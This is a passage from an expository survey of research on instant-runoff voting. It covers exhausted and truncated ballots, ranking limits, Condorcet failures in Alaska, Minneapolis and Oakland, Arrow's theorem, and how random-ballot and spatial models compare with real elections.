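FairVote's *What if Voters Don't Rank all the Candidates?*, written with the Herbert Institute at Utah Valley University, argues that exhausted ballots are not a problem. It compares them to votes for minor candidates under plurality and to the drop in turnout before a separate runoff, since those voters also do not help choose between the finalists. Clelland adds that no voting system can guarantee the winner a majority of all votes when more than two candidates run. These are good answers to the charge that IRV is worse than plurality in this respect, but they do not show that IRV guarantees majority winners. Graham-Squire and McCune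 advise IRV's supporters to stop claiming that it does.

A candidate who wins with less than half of all ballots can still be the Condorcet winner, as Melgar was in San Francisco's District 7 in 2020 with 47.2%. It is more useful to check whether the exhausted ballots could have changed the result than whether the winner had a majority of all ballots.

Suppose the winner leads the last round by *m* votes and *e* ballots have exhausted. If every exhausted ballot now supports one finalist or the other, the loser needs more than this share of them:

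1/2 + *m* / (2*e*)

*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applies this formula to 54 New York City primaries from 2021 and 52 Alaskan elections from 2024. The runner-up could in principle have won 27 of the New York contests and four of the Alaskan ones. To estimate how likely this was, the study completed the exhausted ballots under several models of voters' preferences. Only three of the 106 results would probably have changed.

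The most prominent case was New York's Democratic mayoral primary, in which Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes after 140,202 ballots had been exhausted. Garcia would have needed 52.6% of those ballots to win. Models that filled in the missing rankings without using voters' first choices gave her almost no chance, but she became the likely winner when the study completed each ballot from full rankings with the same first choice. Enough voters had left some of their five ranks blank that the five-candidate limit was not the cause.

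Worst-case assumptions about missing rankings can greatly overstate the effect of exhausted ballots. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) took Scottish multi-seat elections and added the strongest losing candidate as the next choice on every partial ballot that had left that candidate unranked. This changed the winners in 745 of 1,070 elections, but the study calls it highly unlikely that voters would have ranked candidates this way.

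### Three ways to read a blank

Suppose a voter ranks A and leaves B and C blank. Researchers can treat that ballot in three main ways:

- **Tied for last.** The ballot counts for A against each of the others, but not between B and C.
- **No opinion.** The voter may know nothing about B or C, so the ballot does not count in any comparison involving them.
- **Filled in.** The researcher estimates which of B and C the voter would have ranked higher, usually from other voters who ranked A first.

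Most failure rates calculated from real ballots use the first reading. Dickerson, Martin and McCune prefer it in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* because it uses exactly the information voters gave. Election offices also follow it, since an IRV count includes a ballot ranking only A until A is eliminated, then sets it aside.

Assuming that voters have no opinion about the candidates they leave unranked makes sense for a long list of obscure candidates, but less sense in a contest between three well-known ones. Someone who ranks only A almost certainly prefers A to the other two, and counting the ballot this way ignores that preference.

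McCune and Wilson fill in the blanks proportionally. If 100 voters rank only A, 30 rank A > B > C, and 20 rank A > C > B, they count 60 of the 100 single-choice ballots as A > B > C and 40 as A > C > B. This assumes that people who rank one candidate have the same preferences as people who rank more. That may be wrong, since a voter who ranks only A may see no difference between B and C.

### Why short ballots make voting rules agree

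Plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method would elect the same person if every voter ranked only one candidate. Candidate A would beat candidate B head to head whenever A had more first choices, so the candidate with the most first choices would also be the Condorcet winner.

Ballots can conceal a Condorcet failure even if only some voters rank a single candidate. In the earlier 100-ballot election, IRV elected A although C, the Condorcet winner, beat A by 60 to 40. Of C's 60 votes, 35 came from B's supporters, who ranked C above A. If 40% of each candidate's supporters had ranked only their first choice, C would still have beaten A, by 46 to 40. If 60% had done so, C would have lost to A by 39 to 40. A would then have been the Condorcet winner on the ballots, and the election would have counted as a success for IRV, even though no voter's preferences had changed.

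Compromise candidates lose the most from short ballots because they depend on second choices from their rivals' supporters. Those supporters may be especially likely to rank nobody else if the rivals are the front-runners.

Calia and colleagues think short ballots may explain why voting rules agreed more often in their data than they had expected. They suspect that agreement generally rises with the share of single-choice ballots, but they have not proved it. McCune and Wilson's search for weak IRV winners among the last three candidates provides some evidence. One of their measures was Bucklin voting, under which the weakest candidate usually has the fewest first and second choices combined if nobody has a first-choice majority. They searched the actual ballots and then searched again after filling in the single-choice ballots:

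| Collection | Contests | IRV winner weakest, actual ballots | IRV winner weakest, completed ballots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 401 | 2 | 9 |
| Australian | 325 | 0 | 11 |
| Scottish | 1,128 | 26 | 62 |

Filling in the ballots made this kind of disagreement more common in all three collections. It made little difference under the Borda count, where the IRV winner was the weakest candidate in at most one American contest either way. McCune and Wilson do not report how many Condorcet failures occur with the completed ballots, so the effect on IRV's 1.1% failure rate is unknown. That rate may be correct for the preferences voters recorded and still be too low for their private preferences.

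### Would full rankings change the known cases?

The formula for exhausted ballots also applies to any head-to-head count. In Alaska, Begich beat Peltola by 8,442 votes, but 21,237 voters ranked only Palin. If all of them had chosen between the other two, Peltola would have needed at least 14,840 of their votes, or 70%, to overtake Begich. Among the Palin voters who did choose between the two, only 10% preferred Peltola.

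Begich's win over Palin was completely safe. Palin would still have lost if all 23,733 voters who ranked only Peltola had put her second.

The same calculation gives these results for other close comparisons in the four American contests with a Condorcet failure or a cycle. The last column covers voters who had the same favourite among the three candidates but did choose between the other two:

| Result | Ballots ranking neither | Number the loser needed | Loser's share among similar voters who chose |
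| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska: Begich beats Peltola | 21,237 | 14,840 (70%) | 10% |
| Burlington: Montroll beats Kiss | 1,289 | 940 (73%) | 25% |
| Minneapolis: Worlobah beats Arab | 822 | 421 (51%) | 40% |
| Minneapolis: Gordon beats Worlobah | 1,572 | 823 (52%) | 45% |
| Minneapolis: Arab beats Gordon | 492 | 359 (73%) | 54% |
| Oakland: Manigo beats Hutchinson | 3,740 | 1,895 (51%) | 49% |
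| Oakland: Hutchinson beats Resnick | 1,846 | 1,052 (57%) | 34% |
| Oakland: Resnick beats Manigo | 2,327 | 1,464 (63%) | 60% |

The two Condorcet failures look secure, because reversing them would require voters who ranked only Palin or only Wright to have had sharply different preferences among the remaining candidates from the candidate's other supporters. Some difference is plausible. Palin called ranked-choice voting "crazy" and "convoluted", as Graham-Squire and McCune note, and some of her supporters may have refused to rank a second candidate for that reason. But there is no obvious reason such voters would have preferred a Democrat to a Republican by more than two to one.

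Full rankings could also have changed who won under IRV in Alaska, but only if Begich's exhausted ballots had favored Palin more strongly than his other ballots did. Peltola beat Palin by 5,240 votes in the last round, after 11,290 of Begich's ballots had exhausted. Palin needed 73% of those ballots to win, but only 64% of Begich's voters who chose between the two preferred her. At that rate, Peltola would still have won by about 2,200 votes.

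The cycles could be overturned much more easily. In Minneapolis's Ward 2, the three margins were 19, 73 and 225 votes, and reversing any one of them would have produced a Condorcet winner. If Arab had received 421 of the 822 ballots that ranked only Gordon among the final three, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner and would also have won under IRV. If Worlobah, the actual winner, had beaten Gordon head-to-head, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner. If Gordon had beaten Arab head-to-head, IRV would have eliminated the Condorcet winner, and the number of such failures in Graham-Squire and McCune's collection would have risen from two to three.

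Some of these 2,886 voters may have wanted to rank more of the final three, but anyone who used two of the three allowed rankings on Anderson and Gaskin could rank only one more candidate. Oakland's voters did not face this limit, but the cycle there is just as fragile. If the voters who ranked only Resnick had favoured Hutchinson over Manigo by 1,895 to 1,845, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner.

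Applying each reading to the last three candidates gives the following Condorcet winners. For the no-opinion reading, the calculation simply leaves out every ballot that ranks only one of the three:

| Contest | Tied for last | No opinion | Filled in proportionally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich | Begich | Begich |
| Burlington, 2009 | Montroll | Montroll | Montroll |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | none | Worlobah | none |
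| Oakland District 4, 2022 | none | Manigo | none |

Both cycles remain under McCune and Wilson's method, though the smallest margin in Oakland is only about 100 votes. Under the no-opinion reading, Worlobah beats Arab by 3,564 to 2,465 and Gordon by 3,143 to 2,886. Arab does badly because almost half of Arab's ballots ranked neither of the other two, compared with 17% of Worlobah's. In Oakland, the same reading makes Manigo the Condorcet winner, and because IRV eliminated Manigo, the election becomes a Condorcet failure. These results are a poor guide to what voters wanted, because they leave out 1,572 votes for Arab and 3,740 for Resnick. But they show that whether an election has a Condorcet winner can depend on how a researcher treats blank rankings.

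### What a ranking limit does

A limit on how many candidates voters can rank can change the IRV winner, even if voters rank their favourites in the same order. Dickerson, Martin and McCune give an example with 500 ballots and four candidates. With one ranking per voter, B wins with 139 first choices. With two, D beats A in the last round by 173 to 172. With three, A beats D by 309 to 191, mainly because 137 voters ranked B first, C second and A third, and the shorter ballots had no room for A.

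In theory, changing the limit on how many candidates voters may rank can produce as many as *n* − 1 different winners in a contest with *n* candidates. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* points out that plurality is the extreme case, because it gives the same result as IRV with a limit of one.

To find out how often limits matter in practice, Dickerson and colleagues collected 1,171 elections in which voters could rank every candidate and nobody had a first-choice majority. They deleted every ranking below a chosen limit, counted the ballots again and compared the winner with the one from the full ballots. They also checked how often IRV elected the Condorcet winner:

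| Ranking limit | Same winner as with no limit | Condorcet winner elected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.8% |

Each row includes only elections with enough candidates for the limit to matter. Most of the benefit of ranking comes from the second and third choices. A longer ballot usually helps the Condorcet winner, but in seven elections the Condorcet winner lost with full ballots and would have won under a shorter limit.

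The last column understates IRV's failures because it leaves out 52 elections in which the Condorcet winner lost under every limit. Including these and the seven that the Condorcet winner lost only with longer ballots, the Condorcet winner lost 59 of the 1,158 elections that had one, or 5.1%. This is far above the American rate of 1.1%, but 1,066 of the 1,171 elections were Scottish, and nearly all of those filled several seats. Dickerson and colleagues note that such elections tend to be very close when counted as if for one seat.

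Only 132 of the elections were actually for a single seat. A ranking limit of two or more changed the winner in just three of them. One was the 2021 Republican primary for New York City's District 50, where Mario Kepi would have won with a limit of one or two, but David Carr won with three or four. The other two were Scottish by-elections.

These results suggest that Minneapolis's limit of three and New York's limit of five rarely change who wins, but the test has two weaknesses. Many voters in these elections had already ranked only a few candidates, so deleting the lower ranks often removed nothing. The test also assumes that voters would keep the same top choices under a limit. In a large field, someone with only three rankings might leave out a favourite who is unlikely to win and rank a stronger candidate instead.

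## What theorems and random-ballot models predict

Theorists studied spoilers and Condorcet winners who lose long before researchers could look for them in cast vote records. They proved what ranked voting rules can and cannot guarantee, and calculated how often a rule would fail if voters filled in their ballots at random. Most of these calculated rates are several times higher than those in real elections.

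### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies to rules that turn ranked ballots into a complete order of finish. IRV gives such an order if we list the candidates from the winner back to the first one eliminated. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, set out the theorem and its conditions. With three or more candidates, no rule can meet all of these:

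- The rule gives an order of finish for every possible set of ballots.
- If every voter ranks A above B, A finishes above B. This condition is called unanimity.
- Whether A finishes above B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single voter's ranking always becomes the order of finish. A voter with that power would be a dictator.

With only two candidates, majority rule meets every condition. With three candidates, a rule that always copied one voter's ballot would meet every condition except the ban on dictators. Deciding each pair of candidates by majority meets every condition except the first, because majorities can form a cycle, which leaves no order of finish.

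IRV has no dictator, and it respects unanimity unless there are ties. If everyone ranks A above B, then B has no votes while A is still in the count, so B is eliminated before A. IRV must therefore violate independence on some ballots. It does so in the earlier 100-ballot election, where 40 voters rank A, C, B; 35 rank B, C, A; and 25 rank C, A, B. IRV's order of finish is A, B, C. If the 35 voters who ranked B first move B to last place, their ballots become C, A, B. C then beats A by 60 to 40, although no voter has changed how they rank A relative to C.

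Moving B to the bottom of those ballots has much the same effect as removing B. Sana and colleagues prove that a rule satisfies independence if and only if removing a candidate never changes the order of the others. Independence implies this because deleting a candidate doesn't change how anyone ranks the rest. For the converse, suppose each voter has the same preference between A and B in two sets of ballots. Removing all the other candidates, one at a time, makes the two sets identical, so the rule must then order A and B the same way on both. If no removal changed their order, the rule must also have ordered them the same way at the start.

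The removal test for spoilers is narrower than Arrow's independence condition because it checks only whether the winner changes. Every spoiler shows a violation of that condition, but the condition can also be violated without one, as in Pierce County's 2008 race for county executive. IRV ranked the last three candidates in the order McCarthy, Bunney, Goings. McCarthy still wins if either loser is removed, but if McCarthy is removed, Goings beats Bunney, which reverses their order.

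### What the theorem leaves open

A rule fails Arrow's independence test if it violates independence on even one set of ballots. There are about 97 million ways to divide 100 voters among the six possible rankings of three candidates, and a rule would fail whether it violated independence on one of them or on half. The theorem therefore shows that no acceptable ranked rule can avoid violations entirely, but not how often they happen or which rule has the fewest.

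It also doesn't prove that violating independence is always bad. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60% of voters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so B wins by 140 points to 120 for every 100 voters. Without C, A would win. The Borda count therefore violates independence, but one could argue that it uses relevant information. The minority ranked C between B and A, which may mean they strongly prefer B to A, while the majority ranked B just below A.

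Eric Maskin and Edward Foley used independence to argue that Begich should have won in Alaska. Maskin has also studied a weaker version of the condition, which, as Sana and colleagues explain, allows the result to depend on how many candidates a voter ranks between A and B. He showed that this version can be used to single out the Borda count.

### Measuring violations by degree

Arrow's conditions are pass-or-fail, so a rule fails whether it swaps two minor candidates or reverses the whole order. Sana and colleagues instead give each election two scores between 0 and 1.

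For the independence score, they remove each candidate in turn, count the ballots again and record how many pairs of remaining candidates have swapped places. With *m* candidates, there are *m* removals, and each leaves (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 pairs to check. The score is:

1 − (number of swapped pairs) / (*m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2)

The other score measures how far the order of finish goes against majorities. For each pair of candidates, Sana and colleagues calculate the share of voters who agree with the order of finish, counting a voter who ranks neither candidate as half in agreement. If the lowest share, *a*, is below one-half, the score is *a*/(1 − *a*). Otherwise, it is 1. In these terms, Arrow's theorem means that only a dictatorship can have an independence score of 1 and a majority score above 0 on every set of ballots.

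Applying both formulas to the last three candidates in four American elections gives these results:

| Election | IRV order of finish | Swapped pairs, out of 3 | Independence score | Majority score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Melgar, Engardio, Nguyen | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah, Arab, Gordon | 1 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Burlington, 2009 | Kiss, Wright, Montroll | 2 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
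| Alaska, August 2022 | Peltola, Palin, Begich | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The majority score reflects the size of the majorities that IRV overrules, which a count of failures misses. In Ward 2, IRV overruled a majority that preferred Gordon to Worlobah by only 73 votes, while Alaska's order of finish went against a much larger majority.

But neither score is specifically about who wins. Alaska's majority score is low mainly because IRV placed Palin above Begich, an order that about 40% of voters agreed with. IRV also placed Peltola above Begich, which decided who went to Congress. About 48% of voters agreed with that order, and it doesn't affect the score. Pierce County and Ward 2 both have an independence score of 0.67, although removing a loser would have changed the winner only in Ward 2.

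Sana and colleagues scored five voting rules, including the single transferable vote (the multi-seat version of IRV that Scotland uses), on 1,070 Scottish council elections. In Renfrewshire's Ward 2 in 2022, all five rules put Cathy McEwan, the Condorcet winner, first, but the Borda count had an independence score of 0.93, compared with 0.80 for plurality and 0.73 for the single transferable vote. Removing each of the five candidates in turn gives 30 pairs to check, so two pairs swapped places under the Borda count, six under plurality and eight under the single transferable vote.

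Across all the Scottish elections, the Borda count most often had the highest score on both measures. This is weak evidence about single-winner IRV, because the elections filled several seats and Sana and colleagues had to build an order of finish from a count designed to choose a group of winners. A method with a stable order of finish also doesn't necessarily elect Condorcet winners reliably. In Calia and colleagues' single-seat contests, the Borda count failed to elect them more often than IRV did.

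Sana and colleagues avoid calling Arrow's conditions "fairness" criteria. They point out that stability and respect for majorities can conflict with other aims of political representation, such as giving sizable minorities a share of the seats.

### Two ways of drawing ballots at random

To estimate how often a rule fails without using real ballots, researchers must assume how likely each set of ballots is, and two assumptions are standard.

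Under the impartial culture model, each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three candidates there are six rankings, so McCune and Wilson compare this to each voter rolling a die. Under the impartial anonymous culture model, every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. With 100 voters, for example, all of them choosing one particular ranking is as likely as any particular near-even split.

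Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, explain the difference between impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture with an urn containing six balls of different colours, each representing a different ranking. Under impartial culture, each voter draws a ball at random, takes the ranking it represents and puts it back. Under impartial anonymous culture, each voter also adds another ball of the same colour, which makes later voters more likely to agree with earlier ones. The second voter then matches the first with probability 2/7 instead of 1/6.

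With three candidates and a large electorate, impartial culture gives each ranking very close to one-sixth of the voters, so every candidate gets about a third of first choices and nobody gets a majority. Impartial anonymous culture allows any mixture of rankings, including very lopsided ones. Under this model, one candidate has a first-choice majority in 9/16 (56%) of elections.

### Predictions for three candidates

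Under impartial culture, A has an even chance of beating B and an even chance of beating C. These results are related, because four of the six rankings put A either above both rivals or below both, and only two put A between them. The correlation between the two margins is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 1/3. With many voters, the margins follow a normal distribution, and the probability that A wins both comparisons is:

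1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304

B and C have the same chance, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is 3 × 0.304, or about 91.2%. If the comparisons were independent, it would be 75%.

Gehrlein and Lepelley (2018), in *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes*, report this result and calculate how often different rules elect the Condorcet winner. Their figures for impartial anonymous culture imply that a Condorcet winner exists with probability 15/16. For very large electorates in which everyone votes, the two models predict:

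| | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Condorcet winner exists | 91.2% | 93.75% |
| IRV elects the Condorcet winner | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Plurality elects the Condorcet winner | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Plurality elects the Condorcet loser | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The last three rows cover only elections with a Condorcet winner. IRV elects that candidate almost equally often under both models. Plurality does so much more often under impartial anonymous culture, because many of those elections have a candidate with a majority of first choices, who is always the Condorcet winner and always wins under plurality.

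### More candidates

With more candidates, a Condorcet winner has to beat more rivals, so fewer random elections have one. Merrill (1984) simulated elections in a "random society" with different numbers of candidates. Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, reprints the results for 25 voters:

| Candidates | Condorcet winner exists | IRV elects that candidate | Borda count does | Plurality does |
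| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 91.6% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 89.1% | 86.2% | 62.1% |
| 7 | 64.3% | 84.8% | 85.3% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 77.9% | 84.3% | 42.6% |

The three-candidate results are close to those for very large electorates, so using only 25 voters matters little here. The number of candidates matters much more. With ten candidates, nearly half the elections have no Condorcet winner, and when there is one, IRV fails to elect that candidate more than a fifth of the time.

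Real elections show no such decline. The American contests Todd and Volić studied averaged five candidates, and 99.6% had a Condorcet winner, compared with 75.8% in the simulation. The Scottish contests averaged seven candidates, and 98.7% had a Condorcet winner, compared with 64.3% in the simulation.

The simulation can also be a poor guide to which rule is better. The Borda count does better than IRV in the simulation when there are seven or more candidates, but Calia and colleagues found that IRV elected more Condorcet winners on real ballots.

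### Predicted and observed rates

A fair comparison has to treat contests with a first-choice majority separately, because IRV cannot fail in them. Under the impartial anonymous culture model, 56% of elections have such a majority, and removing them more than doubles every failure rate. Removing them barely changes the rates under the impartial culture model, which produces almost no majorities in large electorates.

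The rates from real elections below come from Todd and Volić, Calia and colleagues, Fox and Bruyns, and Graham-Squire and McCune. The predictions are for three-candidate elections, so the spoiler rates follow from how often there is no Condorcet winner or the Condorcet winner loses.

| | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture | Real ballots, mostly American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All contests** | | | |
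| No Condorcet winner | 8.8% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| IRV rejects the Condorcet winner | 3.7% | 3.1% | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| Plurality rejects the Condorcet winner | 24.3% | 11.9% | 7.3% |
| Spoiler under IRV | 12.2% | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| **No first-choice majority** | | | |
| No Condorcet winner | 8.8% | 14.3% | 1.0% |
| IRV rejects the Condorcet winner | 3.7% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Plurality rejects the Condorcet winner | 24.3% | 29.6% | about 16% |
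| Spoiler under IRV | 12.2% | 21.0% | 1.6% |

The models' predictions are least accurate for cycles. Of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 contests, one had no Condorcet winner, whereas impartial culture predicts about 16 and impartial anonymous culture 26.

The evidence on Condorcet failures is less decisive. The 95% confidence interval for IRV's failure rate in those contests is about 0.1% to 3.9%, which just includes impartial culture's prediction of 3.7%. But that prediction is for three candidates, and many of the real contests had more. With five candidates, IRV rejected 10.9% of Condorcet winners in Merrill's simulation, which is far outside the interval.

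Both models correctly predict that plurality rejects many more Condorcet winners than IRV does.

### Why random ballots fail so often

Impartial culture makes every head-to-head contest nearly a tie. With 10,000 voters, each candidate's share of the vote is between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. Adding voters brings the shares closer to 50%, so chance still decides who wins.

Gehrlein and Lepelley (2018) found that random abstention often changes the outcome under impartial culture. If each member of a very large electorate has a 10% chance of staying home, regardless of preference, there is only an 84% chance that the full electorate's Condorcet winner is also the Condorcet winner among those who vote. Real results are much less sensitive to random abstention. If a random 10% of Alaska's voters had stayed home in August 2022, Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola would have shrunk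 from 8,442 votes to about 7,600, give or take a few hundred.

In a large electorate, random variation among voters is unlikely to reverse even a slight preference in the population between two candidates. A cycle then requires the population's own preferences to be cyclical.

Front-runners explain only part of the gap between random-ballot models and real elections. Under impartial anonymous culture, a candidate has a first-choice majority 56% of the time, close to the 54% in Fox and Bruyns's American collection. But when no candidate has a majority, the model predicts 14 times as many contests without a Condorcet winner as Fox and Bruyns found.

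Much of the remaining difference comes from political structure, which makes some rankings far more common than others. In surveys from 253 national elections, Barbaro and Kurella tested whether respondents ranked each party or candidate at random. They rejected this for 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates. They also found only five cycles among all 8,099 possible groups of three. Impartial culture predicts about 710 and impartial anonymous culture about 506.

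Incomplete ballots also widen the gap. Both models assume that every voter ranks all the candidates, and different rules are more likely to agree when some voters don't. But incomplete ballots can't explain the lack of cycles in the surveys, because Barbaro and Kurella got much the same result when they filled in missing ratings.

### Why researchers still use the models

Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010) write that nobody has ever claimed these assumptions are realistic. They defend the assumptions as a way to show that the most extreme voting paradoxes should be rare. Neither model gives any candidate an expected head-to-head advantage over another, so both should exaggerate how often cycles occur. If cycles appear in fewer than 9% of three-candidate elections even in these models, they should be rarer in most real ones.

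The models also give exact answers for rules that no government uses and provide a baseline for judging other results. McCune and Wilson call impartial culture a "worst-case" environment and compare it with models that include political positions, to separate the effects of chance from those of ideology.

Random-ballot models are not literally the worst case. If a third of the population ranks A, B, C, a third ranks B, C, A and a third ranks C, A, B, a large electorate drawn from it will almost always have a cycle. Some rates on real ballots are also higher than the models predict. McCune and Wilson reduced Scottish contests to three candidates, filled in the missing rankings and found that IRV elected the candidate with the most last places in 9.0% of them, compared with predictions of 7.2% under impartial culture and 6.4% under impartial anonymous culture. The Scottish rate is probably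 high because parties run several candidates for several seats. It fell to 3.4% when McCune and Wilson kept one candidate per party.

Sana and colleagues cite a sharper criticism by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who reviewed 11 models, including these two, and found that none was based on a belief that it might describe the rankings in actual elections.

Plassmann and Tideman instead fitted a model to rankings from real elections and surveys. They represented voters and three candidates as points on a plane, had voters prefer nearer candidates, and adjusted the positions until the simulated results resembled the real ones. With many voters, cycles occurred in about 0.085% of the simulated elections, which is about a hundredth of the rate under impartial culture and close to the 0.06% that Barbaro and Kurella found among groups of three.

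The fitted model may predict too few cycles for American elections. Todd and Volić found two contests without a Condorcet winner among 538. At the model's predicted rate, the chance of finding two or more would be only about 8%. But the model covers only three candidates, and many of those contests had more.

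## What models of political position predict

Plassmann and Tideman's simulation is a spatial model, in which voters prefer the candidates nearest to them. Spatial models produce few cycles or none, much like real elections. But many of them predict that the Condorcet winner will lose under IRV far more often than has happened in American elections, especially when several strong candidates run or voters cluster at the political extremes.

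### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

Suppose everyone agrees on the order of the candidates from left to right. Foley and Maskin call a voter's preferences single-peaked if, on each side of their favourite, the voter prefers candidates closer to that favourite in this order. A graph of the voter's satisfaction with each candidate, arranged from left to right, would have a single peak at the favourite.

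With three candidates in the order L, M, R, this allows four of the six possible rankings. Voters who like L or R best must rank M second, while M's supporters can put either rival second. The two excluded rankings are the ones with M last.

This is the condition for Duncan Black's median voter theorem, the basis of the compromise argument for Begich. The theorem says that if voters are lined up by the position of their favourite candidates, the middle voter's favourite, X, must be the Condorcet winner. More than half the voters have a favourite who is either X or someone to the left of X. All of these voters prefer X to any candidate to the right of X, so X beats every candidate on that side. The same argument in reverse covers candidates to the left of X.

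The theorem rules out cycles, but X may still have few first choices, so IRV can eliminate X in a centre squeeze. Single-peaked preferences do prevent some other bad results. McCune and Wilson show that under them, with three candidates and complete rankings, IRV cannot elect the candidate with the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate, M, last, so L and R share all the last places. If L beats R in the final round, fewer voters rank L last than R. If L beats M instead, more than half the voters rank L first and R last.

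Real voters follow this pattern only roughly. Foley and Maskin report that in all 100 of Maine's and Alaska's state and federal ranked elections with at least three candidates, the ballots were close enough to single-peaked to produce a Condorcet winner. The pattern fits less well in local elections such as those in Minneapolis and Oakland, where no candidate was clearly in the middle.

### How a simulation measures IRV

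Black's theorem shows which candidate is the Condorcet winner, but not how often IRV elects that candidate. To estimate how often, a researcher chooses how voters are distributed, places the candidates and has each voter rank them from nearest to farthest. A computer counts the ballots under each rule, then repeats the process thousands of times with new candidates.

In the simplest model, voters are evenly spread along a line from 0 to 1 and three candidates stand at random points on it. The candidate nearest the centre is the Condorcet winner. Exactly half the time, this is one of the two outer candidates, who then has a majority of first choices and wins. In the other half, it is the middle candidate, nobody has a majority, and IRV can fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

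Let *m* be the middle candidate's share of first choices. IRV eliminates the middle candidate when *m* is the smallest of the three shares. Adding up the probability of every arrangement in which this happens gives:

24 × (∫ *m*² d*m* from 0 to 1/4 + ∫ *m*(1 − 3*m*) d*m* from 1/4 to 1/3) = 7/36

IRV therefore fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 19% of these elections, or 39% of those without a first-choice majority. The second figure is about 35 times the 1.1% that Graham-Squire and McCune found in real American elections also without a first-choice majority.

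More elaborate simulations vary the number of political issues and how far apart the candidates stand. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) judged voting rules by how often they elected the Condorcet winner and by how satisfied voters were overall with the winner. IRV gave "mixed, but generally intermediate results". The Borda and Coombs rules did well on both measures, and plurality did badly.

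An earlier simulation by Chamberlin and Cohen (1978) shows how much candidates' positions matter. The voting-reform website Accurate Democracy reprints their results for four candidates, four political issues and 1,000 voters. The table gives the percentage of Condorcet winners that each rule elected:

| Voting rule | Random ballots | Candidates close together | Medium spread | Candidates far apart |
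| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRV | 92% | 32% | 60% | 84% |
| Plurality | 69% | 27% | 33% | 70% |
| Borda count | 89% | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| Coombs rule | 91% | 81% | 99% | 99% |

When candidates stand close together near the centre of the electorate, the Condorcet winner usually has rivals on every side and gets few first choices. IRV then elects the Condorcet winner only slightly more often than plurality does. It does so much more often in models that use random ballots, which ignore political positions.

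The rate at which IRV elects the Condorcet winner rises from 32% to 72% with only 21 voters, probably because a small random electorate often leans to one side of the group of candidates. The Condorcet winner is then more likely to be at the edge of the group, with no rival farther out to take first-choice votes.

### Electorates built from a survey

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, replaced these invented electorates with ones based on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They wanted to test reformers' hope that IRV would reduce political polarisation. McCune and colleagues describe how the simulation worked in each state:

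1. Atkinson and colleagues divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal segments.
2. They assigned survey respondents to segments by party identity. Strong Democrats went at the left end, with weaker Democrats and people who leaned Democratic next to them. People who leaned towards neither party went in the middle, and Republicans filled the right side in the same way.
3. They created 100,000 voters in those proportions and gave each a random position within their segment.
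4. They picked four of these voters at random to be the candidates, matching the number in Alaska's general elections.
5. Every voter ranked all four candidates from nearest to farthest.
6. They found the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner, then repeated the election with new candidates, for a total of 100,000 elections.

In an Election Law Blog summary of an earlier draft, Foley gives the number of elections as 250,000 per state and reports that, in every state, Condorcet winners tended to be closer to the median voter than IRV winners were. The gap was much larger in states such as Arizona, where many voters were at each end of the line and few were in the middle. Atkinson and colleagues point out that these are the states where reformers most often promote IRV as a remedy for division.

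The direction of this result was certain in advance, because when all voters rank candidates by distance on a line, the Condorcet winner is always the candidate nearest the median voter, and no rule can elect anyone closer. The simulation shows how large the gap is. McCune and colleagues repeated it with slightly different electorates and found that, averaged across the states, IRV winners were 41% farther from the median than Condorcet winners.

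### What short ballots do to the gap

McCune and colleagues (March 2026) doubted two parts of this design. One was the use of party identity to measure political position, since someone far to the left of most Democrats might not call themselves a strong Democrat. They instead used a survey question that asks people to place themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. In most states, this produced three groups of voters, one in the middle and one on each side. They also moved people in the middle towards the party they favoured to make a more polarised version with two groups.

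Their other doubt was about how the simulated voters behaved. Everyone voted, knew exactly where the candidates stood and ranked all of them. McCune and colleagues changed these assumptions separately and then together. In four-candidate elections, the changes were:

- **Short ballots by distance.** Voters leave out any candidate more than 0.26 away. McCune and colleagues chose this cutoff so that about a third of ballots would rank only one candidate, as in real American elections.
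- **Random short ballots.** Each voter has a 34% chance of ranking one candidate and a 20% chance of ranking two, wherever the candidates stand.
- **Abstention.** Voters stay home if no candidate is within 0.14 of them.
- **Imperfect perception.** Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by a random amount of up to 0.14.

This table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter in four-candidate elections with the more polarised electorates. The line is 1 unit long, and the averages cover 50 states and Washington, DC.

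| Assumptions | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | IRV winner farther by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
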